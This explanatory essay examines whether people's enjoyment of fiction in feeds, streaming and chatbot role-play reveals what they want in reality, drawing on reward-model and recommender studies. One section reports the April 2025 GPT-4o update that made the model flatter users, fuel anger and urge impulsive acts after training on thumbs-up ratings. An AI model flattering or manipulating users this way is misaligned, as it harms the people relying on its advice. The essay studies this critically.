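Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform when the algorithm selected their tweets than when they saw the most recent ones. Yet in the audit, people wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the most recent ones overall, and wanted its political tweets less. These differences are small, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. But the audit is good evidence that time spent can be a poor guide even to what content people want to see, especially in politics.

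Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Relying on stated preferences may therefore make feeds less angry but reduce people's exposure to opposing views.

In a later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to match their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the posts the algorithm promoted tended slightly the other way, with a correlation of −0.15.

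Replies may explain part of the difference. The posts people liked matched their values moderately well, with correlations of 0.25 for Democrats and 0.22 for Republicans, but the correlations for posts they replied to were −0.07 and 0.06. People often reply to disagree, and X may give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This explanation is tentative because the individual engagement data came from only 149 people and the study didn't test what caused the mismatch.

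The correlation of 0.30 is evidence that online choices reveal something about values, but it may not carry over to fiction. People who post about politics are usually saying what they think, so someone who follows them may well agree. The writers of a mafia drama can give the boss good lines without endorsing his outlook. A language model might label the values in Nora's favourite episodes as tradition, family loyalty and power. Comparing these labels with her own values would be a useful test, but neither study made that comparison.

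### Is behaviour more honest than self-report?

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say because, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge, people's statements may not predict their behaviour, and people may give the answers they think a researcher wants. Many recommender systems follow the same principle. Brown quotes the observation that they treat behavioural signals "as more truthful than users' explicit ratings".

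There is good reason to treat viewing as evidence of what people want to watch. If a viewer says in a survey that he mostly watches documentaries but his viewing log is full of car chases, the service should recommend car chases. He may be ashamed of his tastes or have forgotten what he watched.

But people also click to influence the algorithm. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports that 32 of 100 surveyed users of recommendation platforms had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw. Someone might "like" a novel they haven't read to help its author reach more readers. The survey is too small to establish how common this is.

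People may also avoid things they enjoy. In Shirali's model, users with poor self-control can steer an algorithm by refusing tempting content, but only if they think far enough ahead to give up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. An extra button for signalling disinterest would make this easier. Someone who skips a favourite singer at work may be trying to keep similar songs out of later recommendations, and a system could wrongly register the skip as dislike.

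Even honest viewing shows only which programmes Nora prefers. How she votes, or whether she reports a protection racket to the police, would be better behavioural evidence of her attitude to crime. The argument for trusting behaviour therefore supports looking at what she does in real life, where she has to accept the consequences.

### Impulse and make-believe

Much of the recent criticism of recommender systems concerns second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. For example, someone may want to keep scrolling but wish they didn't want to. Brown argues that clicks and viewing time are a poor guide to second-order desires, so recommender systems often encourage people to act against them.

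The problem seems to be common. In an experiment that Brown describes, researchers let people set limits on their smartphone use that were hard to override. Though they weren't paid to, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits into the final weeks. Overall, the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

Lerman separates behaviour, preference and value, and recommends measuring people's considered preferences directly. This would help with impulsive use, but someone can endorse reading about events they would hate to see happen. Nora wants to read her dark romance and is glad to be a person who reads for pleasure. Her first-order and second-order desires agree, so a recommender that served her second-order desires perfectly would still offer her novels about kidnappers, although neither desire is for anyone to be kidnapped.

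Impulsive use and make-believe are therefore separate gaps, and a person can have either one without the other.

| | Endorses watching | Regrets watching |
|---|---|---|
| Does not want the events in reality | Nora watching her planned weeknight episode | Nora starting a fourth episode at 2 a.m. |
| Wants the events in reality | A would-be gangster who loves mafia dramas | A former gang member who misses that life and is trying to give up films about it |

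Studies of impulsive use compare what people watch on impulse with what they would choose on reflection. Regret about watching is a poor guide to a separate question, which is whether viewers want the events of a story in real life. Someone who stays up until 2 a.m. watching a mafia series may regret the lost sleep, but that doesn't show what she thinks of the mafia.

Nora's deliberate choice of a crime drama shows more clearly than an impulsive one that she likes it. If people who like such dramas were more likely to favour real crime, removing accidental viewing from the log would make the rest slightly better evidence of her attitude to real crime. But that evidence would still be weak, because millions of people deliberately choose the genre. A pause after each episode might help Nora stop watching in time for bed, but it wouldn't show the company how she wants her city to be run.

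## How ratings of stories and role-play train chatbots

When a streaming service misjudges what Nora wants, the mistake mostly affects what it offers her next. A chatbot company can use her ratings to change how its model answers everyone, including people who never role-play and want advice about a real partner. If the training data mix stories with requests for advice, ratings from people who enjoyed a fictional villain could affect what the chatbot tells someone living with a partner who mistreats them.

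### What a reward model learns

The reward model used in RLHF gives each answer y to a prompt x a score, r(x, y). Developers look for the scores that make the raters' picks as probable as possible. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, write in this form:

P(A beats B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Suppose raters compare two versions of Nora's scene with the ministers, and 73% choose the one with more grovelling. The reward model then learns to score that version about one point higher.

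The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so a developer could add 100 points to every answer in Nora's scene without changing any prediction. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) points out that in most reward models in use, this added amount is undetermined for every prompt. So if a massacre scene scores 7 and an answer about tenants' rights scores 3, that doesn't mean the raters value massacres more.

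In practice, comparing scores across prompts does provide some information. In *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), six reward models selected the best 30% of answers from a large pool covering many prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average score first made the selected answers less helpful, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale. But "helpful" here means that an answer follows the prompt, so a massacre scene can count as very helpful if the prompt calls for one.

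### Where fiction enters the data

Fiction can enter a chatbot's training through paid comparisons. Ding and colleagues asked trained annotators to rank five possible replies from a chatbot playing a character. The guidelines told them to favour vivid, natural replies that fit the character, and to mark down emotionally flat ones. An annotator who follows these guidelines will rank a frightening tyrant above a kindly one. The choice doesn't even show that the annotator enjoys tyrants, because following the guidelines is part of the job.

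Ordinary users supply ratings too. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a reward signal in a 2025 update (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Some people use ChatGPT for role-play, so a thumbs-up can mean that it played a villain well or that it gave good advice. Role-play services can also train on whether users keep chatting or come back, instead of on ratings.

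How much this matters depends partly on how common fiction is, and the answer varies enormously with the service.

| Population | What the figure counts | Role-play and related uses |
|---|---|---|
| Users of ChatGPT's consumer product, up to July 2025 | Messages | 0.4% games and role-play, 1.4% writing fiction |
| Users of Claude, reported in June 2025 | Conversations | Under 0.5% companionship and role-play together |
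| Users of open-weight models through OpenRouter, from May to November 2025 | Tokens (pieces of text) | About 52% role-play |
| American adults, February 2026 | People | 25% ever use chatbots for fun or entertainment, 4% for companionship |

The ChatGPT figures come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues), a study by OpenAI and outside economists. It drew on 1.58 million messages, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives the role-play share, and *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* gives the fiction-writing share. Even 0.4% of 2.5 billion daily messages is 10 million messages a day. The Claude figure is Anthropic's own, reported by Iyer (2025) in *People use AI for companionship much less than we’re led to think*.

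*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from apps and developers to hundreds of models. It found that role-play dominated the use of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and suggests that these models attract role-players because they often have weaker content filters. Across all models on OpenRouter, programming was the largest use and passed 50% of tokens by late 2025.

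The 52% is a share of text, not people, so one user with a very long story can outweigh hundreds who ask short questions. An automatic classifier assigned the categories from about 0.25% of prompts, and it counted all adult content as role-play. The newest survey in the table, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), counts people, but "fun or entertainment" includes much more than fiction.

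None of these figures is a share of training data. A developer can pay for as many story comparisons as it likes, and role-players may press the thumbs-up button more or less often than other users.

### A pooled taste for possessiveness

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 comparisons in which one reply is possessive, the other is not, and the two are otherwise equally good. In 600 of them, the chatbot plays the captor in a dark romance, and in the possessive reply he forbids the heroine to leave the house. In the other 400, people want advice, for example about a boyfriend who reads their messages, and the possessive reply tells them that jealousy is a sign of love.

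| Comparisons | Number | Possessive reply wins | Share | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 600 | 480 | 80% | +1.39 |
| Advice | 400 | 40 | 10% | −2.20 |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 520 | 52% | +0.08 |

The log-odds weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. In the Bradley-Terry model, it is the number of points by which the possessive reply should outscore the other one. A reward model given the frame would add 1.39 points for possessiveness in a romance and subtract 2.20 in advice. A model not given the frame would add 0.08 points in both cases. It would predict that people who want advice choose the possessive reply 52% of the time, when they choose it 10% of the time.

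A weight of 0.08 is small, but for advice it should be negative. Training the chatbot towards higher scores will push it slightly towards telling people that jealousy is love. It will also make the romance worse, because making the captor possessive barely raises the score.

The result depends on the mixture. With the same 80% and 10%, the pooled weight changes like this:

| Share of comparisons from role-play | Possessive reply wins overall | Pooled weight |
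|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5% | −1.86 |
| 30% | 31% | −0.80 |
| 57% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 73% | +0.99 |

The risk of bad advice is greatest when fiction makes up most of a chatbot's training data. A general assistant with 5% role-play in its data would get advice nearly right, though it would make Nora's captor too considerate. A role-play service with 90% would write the captor well but give terrible advice to users who stepped out of the story to ask for it.

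*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem. When raters judge in different contexts that the model isn't given, standard Bradley-Terry training combines their judgements by the Borda rule, a voting method that ranks options by how often they beat the alternatives. The rule counts wins but not how much each one matters. If a dull captor reduces a reader's enjoyment by one unit and bad advice about a controlling partner does ten units of harm, then possessiveness does far more harm than good across the 1,000 comparisons, but it still wins 52% of them.

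### Do reward models keep the contexts apart?

A good objection to this example is that a chatbot's prompt usually shows whether the user is playing, even though a click log may not show that Nora was. One user may cast the chatbot as a captor in a gothic novel, while another may write that her boyfriend has asked for her password. A reward model scores the answer together with the prompt, so it can learn that possessiveness is good in the first setting and bad in the second.

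The model has to recognise the setting and also change how much possessiveness counts in it. If it only adds two points to every reply in a role-play, both replies being compared get the bonus, and it cancels out of the formula. Even a model that weighs possessiveness differently in each setting would learn only which replies people choose there, because choices within fiction are not enough to determine what people want in real life.

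Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested part of this ability by replacing each prompt with a generic instruction and scoring the same answers again. With the real prompts, the reward models' average scores for each prompt correlated with average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. With the generic instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. Reward models clearly use the prompt, but the test used only each prompt's average score, which cancels out when a model chooses between two replies to the same prompt.

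Pitis and colleagues tested a case closer to the possessiveness example. They built pairs of answers where the better answer depends on the context. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better essay is about vitamins if the student is in a nutrition class, and about sales if the student is entering a business competition. Without the context, models could only guess. With a description of the student's situation, existing models chose correctly 63% to 81% of the time, and a model that the researchers had trained on pairs like these reached 96%.

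In part of their harder test, they told the models "We are playing a game of nonsense" and asked for ratings unrelated to the quality of the answer. A model that followed the instruction would agree with the original human preferences about half the time, as GPT-4 Turbo did. But one smaller model still agreed 88% of the time on one set of questions. When the instructions asked for bad answers, another small model still chose the good ones 87% of the time.

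These models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's are much more capable, so the error rates are probably out of date. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote that whole dataset, including the pizza example, which made the contexts clearer than real ones tend to be. Training on reversals helped a great deal, and this is the finding most likely to last, since it suggests that models failed to use context partly because their training had seldom required it.

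Ding and colleagues tested reward models on role-play. Seventeen existing open models matched the choices of human judges on 47% to 71% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A model they trained on role-play rankings matched on 88%. Perhaps the general models were applying the standards of a polite assistant to characters who shouldn't be polite, which would be the same leak in the opposite direction. But role-play is also a matter of taste, and the specialised model had an advantage because its annotators used much the same criteria as the judges.

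Both replies in each pair came from the same role-play, so the study can't show whether a preference for cruel characters carries over to advice. A direct test would compare a reward model's scores for one trait, such as possessiveness, in a romance and in a request for help, before and after training on romances. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Pitis and colleagues did this. Their results make it likely that a capable reward model can keep a clearly marked story separate from advice, but less certain that it will when the story is only faintly marked as fiction.

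### Companion chatbots

The fictional frame is least noticeable with companion chatbots, which play a friend or a partner over weeks or months. Chai, an app whose chatbots act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, is an early example of training on engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, its developers, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), describe training reward models on users' behavior instead of asking people which reply was better. One model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another predicted whether the user would accept a reply without pressing the button for a new one, and a third predicted both.

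The chatbot was a small model that the developers had trained further on novels, because training on ordinary conversations had made it bland. It wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score. Over thirty days, the developers compared each version with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
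|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most did least to bring people back. Some replies may have kept users talking without leaving them satisfied, as in the earlier model of moreish clips, but Irvine and colleagues didn't ask users how they felt. Whatever the reason, which content people seemed to want depended on whether engagement was measured by conversation length or by return visits.

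The reward model also received very little of the fictional frame. In most of the experiments, its input was only the last 256 tokens of a conversation, or roughly 200 words. If a user set the scene in the first message, that message would soon fall outside the window. Doubling the window to 512 tokens did not lengthen conversations, so a team working to increase engagement had no reason to give the model more text. Chai's reward models were tiny by current standards, but a developer could limit a much better model's input in the same way.

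Even a full conversation with a companion chatbot may not show what the user wants. Three women might say good night to the same chatbot boyfriend every evening. The first is writing a romance and thinks of him as a character. The second wants a human boyfriend and uses the chatbot as a substitute. The third wants the relationship she already has with the chatbot.

The third woman wants the same things in real life as she does in fiction, so her daily visits to the chatbot are fairly direct evidence of what she wants from life. She is an exception to the claim that engagement with fantasy is weak evidence. But the exception covers only the relationship, not everything the chatbot says in it, since she may want a companion but not a jealous one.

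What a companion chatbot says can also have real effects, unlike Nora's orders to her imaginary ministers. If a chatbot boyfriend begs a user to stay in and she cancels dinner with her sister, her sister eats alone. The same line could be charming in a novel and harmful from a companion, and a reader couldn't tell which it was from the text alone.

Pitis and colleagues prove an inequality that helps to locate the problem. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two replies, c the true context and ĉ the context that the model guesses. A hat over Δ marks the model's estimate. Then:

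|Δ_c − model's answer| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The first term on the right is the error the model would make even when given the correct context. The second is the error from inferring the wrong context. If a reward model has learned both weights perfectly, +1.39 for possessiveness in fiction and −2.20 outside it, its first error is zero. But if it misclassifies a sincere user as a role-player, its second error is 3.59 points, and it will recommend the reply she would almost certainly reject.

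Weighing the two possibilities doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 80% of a companion app's users treat the chatbot as a character and 20% take the relationship seriously, and the model can't tell them apart. The average weight is 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 2.20 = +0.67, so the chatbot plays the possessive boyfriend for everyone. The weight stays positive as long as more than about 61% of users treat the chatbot as a character.

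Researchers who measure chatbot use also have trouble separating role-play from sincere conversation. BGR's *What Do People Use ChatGPT For?* reports that the 0.4% of ChatGPT use classed as games and role-play includes conversations in which users may have treated the chatbot as a girlfriend. That 0.4% could therefore include both people playing a character, such as a pirate, and people in love with the chatbot.

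### Approval and flattery in GPT-4o

The best-known case of user ratings helping to make a chatbot worse did not involve fiction. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing its release.

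The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not work out how much each change contributed. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

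OpenAI knew before the release that a few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the model. Its tests did not measure sycophancy specifically, so a model that pleased people by agreeing with them could pass.

Ratings of flattery and fiction mislead developers in different ways. People who give a thumbs-up to praise want it in real conversation, even if they would be better off without it, while those who approve of a tyrant's speech may only want to read it in a story. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that ratings of role-play made GPT-4o more sycophantic. But the case shows that training on approval of individual replies can change how a model treats people in general, and that a test that averages over all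 users can miss the change.

### Assistants that remember

Some assistants also store notes about a user and add them to later prompts. This could undo chatbots' main advantage over click logs. While Nora is playing, the prompt shows that she is playing. But suppose the assistant saves the note "likes to be obeyed and punishes people who question her" without recording that she was playing. When she asks next month how to deal with a junior colleague who missed a deadline, the prompt will contain a false statement about her character, and even a reward model that reads prompts perfectly will take it into account.

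An assistant could make the same mistake without saving any sentence from the role-play. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo infer a user's profile from the user's choices between answers. Their reward model correctly predicted the choices of five invented users 53% of the time with no profile, 76% with a profile inferred from 32 choices, and 80% with the true profile. This is useful if the choices come from ordinary questions, but if all 32 came from Nora's tyrant scenes, the profile might describe the tyrant rather than Nora.

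When a user's profile is long, the model also has to work out which parts matter. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, gave models about 200 statements of a user's values along with the user's style preferences, then asked which of two answers the user would prefer. The best models were right less than 75% of the time. When they saw only the relevant statements, they were right more than 99% of the time. The second figure is inflated because the researchers had kept only questions that a strong model could answer from the relevant statements. Even so, the rest of the profile clearly made the models less accurate, and a note left over from a role-play would be one more irrelevant statement.

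OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. That finding concerned flattery, and the profiles Ghate and colleagues used contained no fiction, so the risk of storing role-play as fact is untested. It may be small, because a capable assistant might write "enjoys playing a tyrant", which is true and harmless.

Some of these mistakes would be easy to catch. If the assistant offers Nora tax tips for the seaside bookshop she once described in a story, she will tell it the shop doesn't exist. But if it advises her to be harder on her colleague because of a note about the tyrant, she may not notice the mistake and just think the assistant gives rather stern advice.

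## Ways to separate enjoyment in fiction from wants about reality

Five methods can help distinguish enjoyment of a story from a wish that it would come true, each by adding information that a viewing record lacks. The simplest is to ask the person. An assistant that had saved the wrong note about Nora could have discovered its mistake by asking whether she likes people to obey her outside the role-play. Engineers can also label which data come from fiction, compare a person's fictional choices with their real ones, collect moral judgements instead of ratings, or have a language model infer why somebody chose something.

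### Asking people

Asking people can reveal anything they know about themselves and are willing to report. This includes wants about events they will never get to choose, which a record of their choices can't capture.

*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested whether asking people is a good way to predict how they will rate films. It used data from MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender run by a University of Minnesota laboratory. From March 2023 to May 2024, the MovieLens homepage asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. Members made 26,020 guesses, and in 551 cases the same member rated the film at least a day later. Chen and colleagues compared these guesses with MovieLens's predictions and with those of recommenders they had trained on up to 33 million ratings.

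| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the later rating | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| The member's own guess | 0.69 | 72% |
| Trained recommenders | 0.54 to 0.59 | 64% to 67% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 56% |

Guessing at random would put 50% of the pairs in the right order. The members' lead in ordering films over the trained recommenders was small enough to be chance, but their lead in correlation was too large to be chance. When Chen and colleagues added each member's guess to all the machine predictions, the average squared error fell by 26%.

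Members might have rated films to match their earlier guesses. To check this, Chen and colleagues looked at 238 films that members reported as unseen but had actually rated at least a month before and forgotten. The guesses couldn't have influenced these old ratings, yet still correlated with them at 0.67. The machines did at least as well on the same films, at 0.69 to 0.73. They had plenty of data, because most of the films were older and popular and the members were heavy users. Asking members to guess seems to help most where data are scarce.

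This is evidence about which films people like, not about what they want in real life. A member who guesses five stars for a gangster film is only predicting that they will enjoy watching it. People also get a lot of practice at predicting which films they will like, and they find out within two hours whether they were right, but Nora has had no practice at predicting how she would feel about ruling a city.

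Her answer could also suffer from hypothetical bias, the tendency to answer differently when nothing depends on the answer. People often overstate what they would pay for something, as economists find when they then offer to sell it to them. The MovieLens guesses were barely overstated, with later ratings averaging only 0.02 stars lower. Researchers can reduce hypothetical bias by promising to carry out one of a person's answers, picked at random, which they could do for a choice of lunch but not for a choice of government.

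Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others will approve of, is a separate problem. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce it by having participants design a news feed for an invented person instead of themselves. This makes an embarrassing answer easier to give, but the feed may show what participants think suits somebody else.

Asking people directly can give much better evidence than their viewing does, even if most people who have the want deny it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people want crime families to run their city, but only 4 of them admit it when asked, and 1% of the other 990, about 10 people, say yes as a joke or by mistake. A "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 40, compared with at most 1.43 for watching mafia dramas, and raises the probability of the want from 1% to 29%. If 4% of the others wrongly said yes, the ratio would still be 10. A "no" would lower the probability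 only to about 0.6%, because most people with the want would lie.

It is hard to get people to answer at all. MovieLens members ignored 98.8% of the 3 million prompts. A platform can't easily ask fewer questions by reusing old answers, because summaries of what members had guessed about other films didn't noticeably improve the predictions. If the same is true of wants about reality, a platform that has asked someone about family lunches will still need to ask about crime families.

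### Labelling what is fiction

Engineers could instead label each record as fiction or reality and train a separate reward function on each kind. One would describe what Nora enjoys in stories, and the other what she chooses in life. Unlike a single reward model trained on all the records, this would keep the romance captor's possessiveness out of advice about boyfriends.

Labels prevent a false inference, but they don't supply the missing information. The function for reality would contain nothing about tyranny, because Nora has never made a real choice about it. A well-designed system would then report that her preference is unknown. If engineers filled the gap by assuming that the two functions are similar, they would bring back the linking assumption they were trying to avoid.

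In experiments on context-aware reward models, a description of the student's situation helped models choose the right essay, which suggests that labels can help. The experiments didn't test separate functions for fiction and reality, though, and somebody has to assign the labels first.

Small labelling errors can matter a great deal. Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of fictional messages and 95% of sincere ones.

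| Service | Fictional messages per 1,000 | Fictional messages labelled sincere | Sincere messages labelled sincere | Share of "sincere" data that is fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 50 | 2.5 | 902.5 | 0.3% |
| Role-play app | 900 | 45 | 95 | 32% |

On the role-play app, nearly a third of the data for the reality function would be fiction, so a classifier that is adequate for the other company would work poorly here.

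Many messages also don't have a single correct label. Nora sometimes stops in the middle of a scene to ask how Roman emperors really taxed grain, then uses the answer in the story. Engineers can handle this by labelling each message instead of the whole conversation. Labelling is harder when one sentence has two purposes, such as a son's apology to his father in a story that the writer hopes his own father will read.

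A person may also misdescribe what they are doing. Someone embarrassed by a real wish may present it as a story, and a keen role-player may insist, in character, that he means what he says. A system should therefore treat a statement such as "this is only a story" as good evidence but not proof, and estimate the probability that the message is fiction. If that probability is 80%, the message should count mostly towards the fiction function. For decisions with serious consequences, the system needs evidence from outside the story, because the words inside it may be the same whether or not the wish is real.

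### Comparing fictional and real choices

To estimate how closely people's wants in fiction are linked to their wants in reality, researchers need to observe both in the same people. The real choices should require people to give something up, because a choice without any sacrifice has much the same problem as a hypothetical question.

Suppose researchers ask five people to rate, from 0 to 10, how much they enjoy playing as rulers in games. They then give each person £10 and tell them that a group of strangers is about to vote on how to spend a prize. Each person can give up some of the money to make the decision instead of the group.

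| Person | Enjoyment of playing a ruler | Amount paid to decide for others |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | £3 |
| B | 4 | £1 |
| C | 5 | £4 |
| D | 6 | £2 |
| E | 8 | £5 |

The averages are 5 points and £3. To find the slope *a*, multiply each person's distance from the first average by their distance from the second, add the results, and divide by the sum of the squared distances from the first average:

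a = (0 + 2 + 0 − 1 + 6) / (9 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 9) = 7 / 20 = 0.35

Each extra point of enjoyment goes with an extra 35p. But with only five people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −80p to 150p, so the true link could easily be zero or negative. If 500 people showed the same pattern, the interval would shrink to between 30p and 40p.

The larger study would establish that enjoyment is linked to what people pay, but one person's enjoyment would still be a weak guide to what they would pay, because enjoyment explains only about a quarter of the variation. If Nora rates her enjoyment at 9, the best estimate is that she would pay £4.40, but the plausible range is about £2.00 to £6.80.

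The payment is also ambiguous. Nora might pay to decide because she likes power, or because she wants the strangers to spend the prize fairly. Even if she clearly likes deciding how strangers spend a prize, that is very different from wanting a city to live under a tyrant.

Most research on fantasy and conduct has relied on what people say they have done, which is easier to collect but reintroduces the problems of self-report. Researchers who use records of real behaviour instead face selection bias, because people choose which fantasies to try. Selection can be strong even for films. In the MovieLens data, members later rated 10.2% of the films they had expected to give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they had expected to give one. People who try out a fantasy are probably also those who expected to like it in reality, so studying only them would make fantasies look more like wishes than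 they are.

Chen and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to films that members had been unlikely to rate. The correction assumes that they had measured everything that affected whether a member rated a film. That assumption would be much riskier for sexual or violent fantasies, where fear, the law and the lack of a willing partner affect what people try.

Collecting paired data is also unusually intrusive, because a researcher might have to link someone's role-play transcripts to their bank statements, medical records or messages. The researchers in the example above need only two numbers per person, so it would be safer to recruit volunteers, reduce each transcript to a single score on the volunteer's own device, and delete the rest.

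But protecting the volunteers doesn't protect people outside the study. Once a company has an estimate of *a*, it can apply it to Nora's viewing record, although she never joined the study and might have refused. The estimate would be too imprecise to judge her fairly as an individual, but a company that only needs to be right slightly more often than chance might use it anyway.

### Using moral judgements

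A system could also learn from what people think of the events in a story instead of how much they enjoy it. It could use the remarks that readers accept or reject, or the lines that role-players rewrite. Nora's correction to the narrator, that the tyrant only believed he was right to starve the city, is better evidence of her view of famine than all the hours she has spent causing one in fiction.

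Such data can show what a person judges to be right within a story. The experiments on moral refusal suggest that these judgements partly follow people's own values but also change with genre. The data are most useful for ruling out the worst misreadings, such as the idea that Nora approves of starving people. They are less useful for finding out what she wants, since she may believe that giving away half her salary would be admirable without wishing to do it.

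Inferring what people want to watch or read from their values can also cause mistakes. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that ranks posts by the values they express. In one of its studies, users filled in a survey of their personal values, and the system ranked their feeds by the values that mattered most to them. The paper acknowledges that what people want to see may not match their personal values. If Nora's streaming service followed her values, it might replace the mafia drama with a series about honest people. The paper also describes sliders that let users choose which values they want to see, which avoids the mistake because the system doesn't have to infer their content preferences from their personal values.

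People would quickly notice if a service used their moral judgements to assess them. A viewer who knew that accepting a villain's speech might count against him would reject it, regardless of how he felt about it. These judgements are most informative when people make them for the sake of the story, as Nora does when she rewrites a line.

### Inferring reasons, and asking when unsure

A language model can use a whole conversation, where a conventional recommender might use only clicks. It might infer from Nora's reviews of dark romances that she rereads them for the heroine's jokes and the happy endings. It has also been trained on a lot of writing about why people enjoy such books, so it can draw on some of the shared assumptions people use to interpret each other. This gives it a reasonable first guess, though one mostly about readers in general. If Nora's reasons are unusual and she has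 never mentioned them, a more capable model won't have any more evidence about them.

One option is to have the model ask people what they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, tested a language model that interviews people about the social media feed they want. Participants first described a feed in their own words, such as one about research on computer interfaces. They then answered the model's questions about what they would use it for, which topics belonged in it, and what would make a post welcome or unwelcome. Another model used the resulting description to select and rank real posts from Bluesky, a social network that lets users build their own feeds.

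The researchers randomly assigned 400 participants to the interview or a control group. In the interview group, 48% preferred the new feed to the one based on their first description, 29% preferred the old one, and 23% had no preference. The control group revised their descriptions by hand, with written instructions similar to the interviewer's, and split almost evenly between the old feed and the new one. The interview helped most when people's first descriptions had left out their more specific tastes.

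Popowski and colleagues conclude that people find it hard to describe what they want in advance because they don't foresee the borderline cases. Someone who asks for a light-hearted feed may not have considered how much sarcasm they can stand. People's answers can therefore be incomplete even when they are honest and unashamed. Follow-up questions seem to reduce this problem, but nearly three in ten people preferred their own first attempt, so an interviewer can also lead people away from what they like.

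Users who can steer a feed in plain words can separate the fiction they enjoy from the real events they don't want to see. Nora could write, "I love invented gangsters, but please keep real shootings out of my feed," a distinction her viewing record could never show. However, the study measured how satisfied people were with posts, so it provides no evidence that a similar interview could reveal what they want to happen outside the feed.

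The chatbot should ask Nora whether she really favours famine when it is about to use what it inferred from the story for something else, such as advice about her junior colleague. Stopping the scene to ask would spoil it for no benefit, since nothing in the story depends on the answer.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI now addresses several of these problems in its Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026. Under the Spec, models should serve what people value, within firm limits. Instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what that is, but the Spec doesn't ask for blind obedience. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should grasp what people actually want instead of following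 instructions word for word.

Nora's instructions are a good signal in her role-play as long as the model understands what she is asking for. When she orders the grain stores burned, she is telling the chatbot to write a scene in which they burn. The instruction is clear evidence of the content she wants, but it contains no claim about real grain. Treating it as the clearest signal of her values in general would be the same mistake as relying on clicks.

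OpenAI's new rules on context help keep an assistant from turning Nora's tyrant into a note about her character. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, a model should not store a request made in one setting as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. If something is unclear or sensitive, or if a mistake would have serious consequences, the model should state its assumption or ask.

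The Spec also limits where a model may use what it remembers. In one example, a user has told the model she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. The same principle would keep any mention of Nora's dark romances out of her work emails, even if a note about them were accurate.

A model should also treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation. This matters when a model role-playing with Nora can also use her email. If the tyrant orders a threatening letter to the treasurer, the model should write the letter in the story but not email it, because a real treasurer might receive it.

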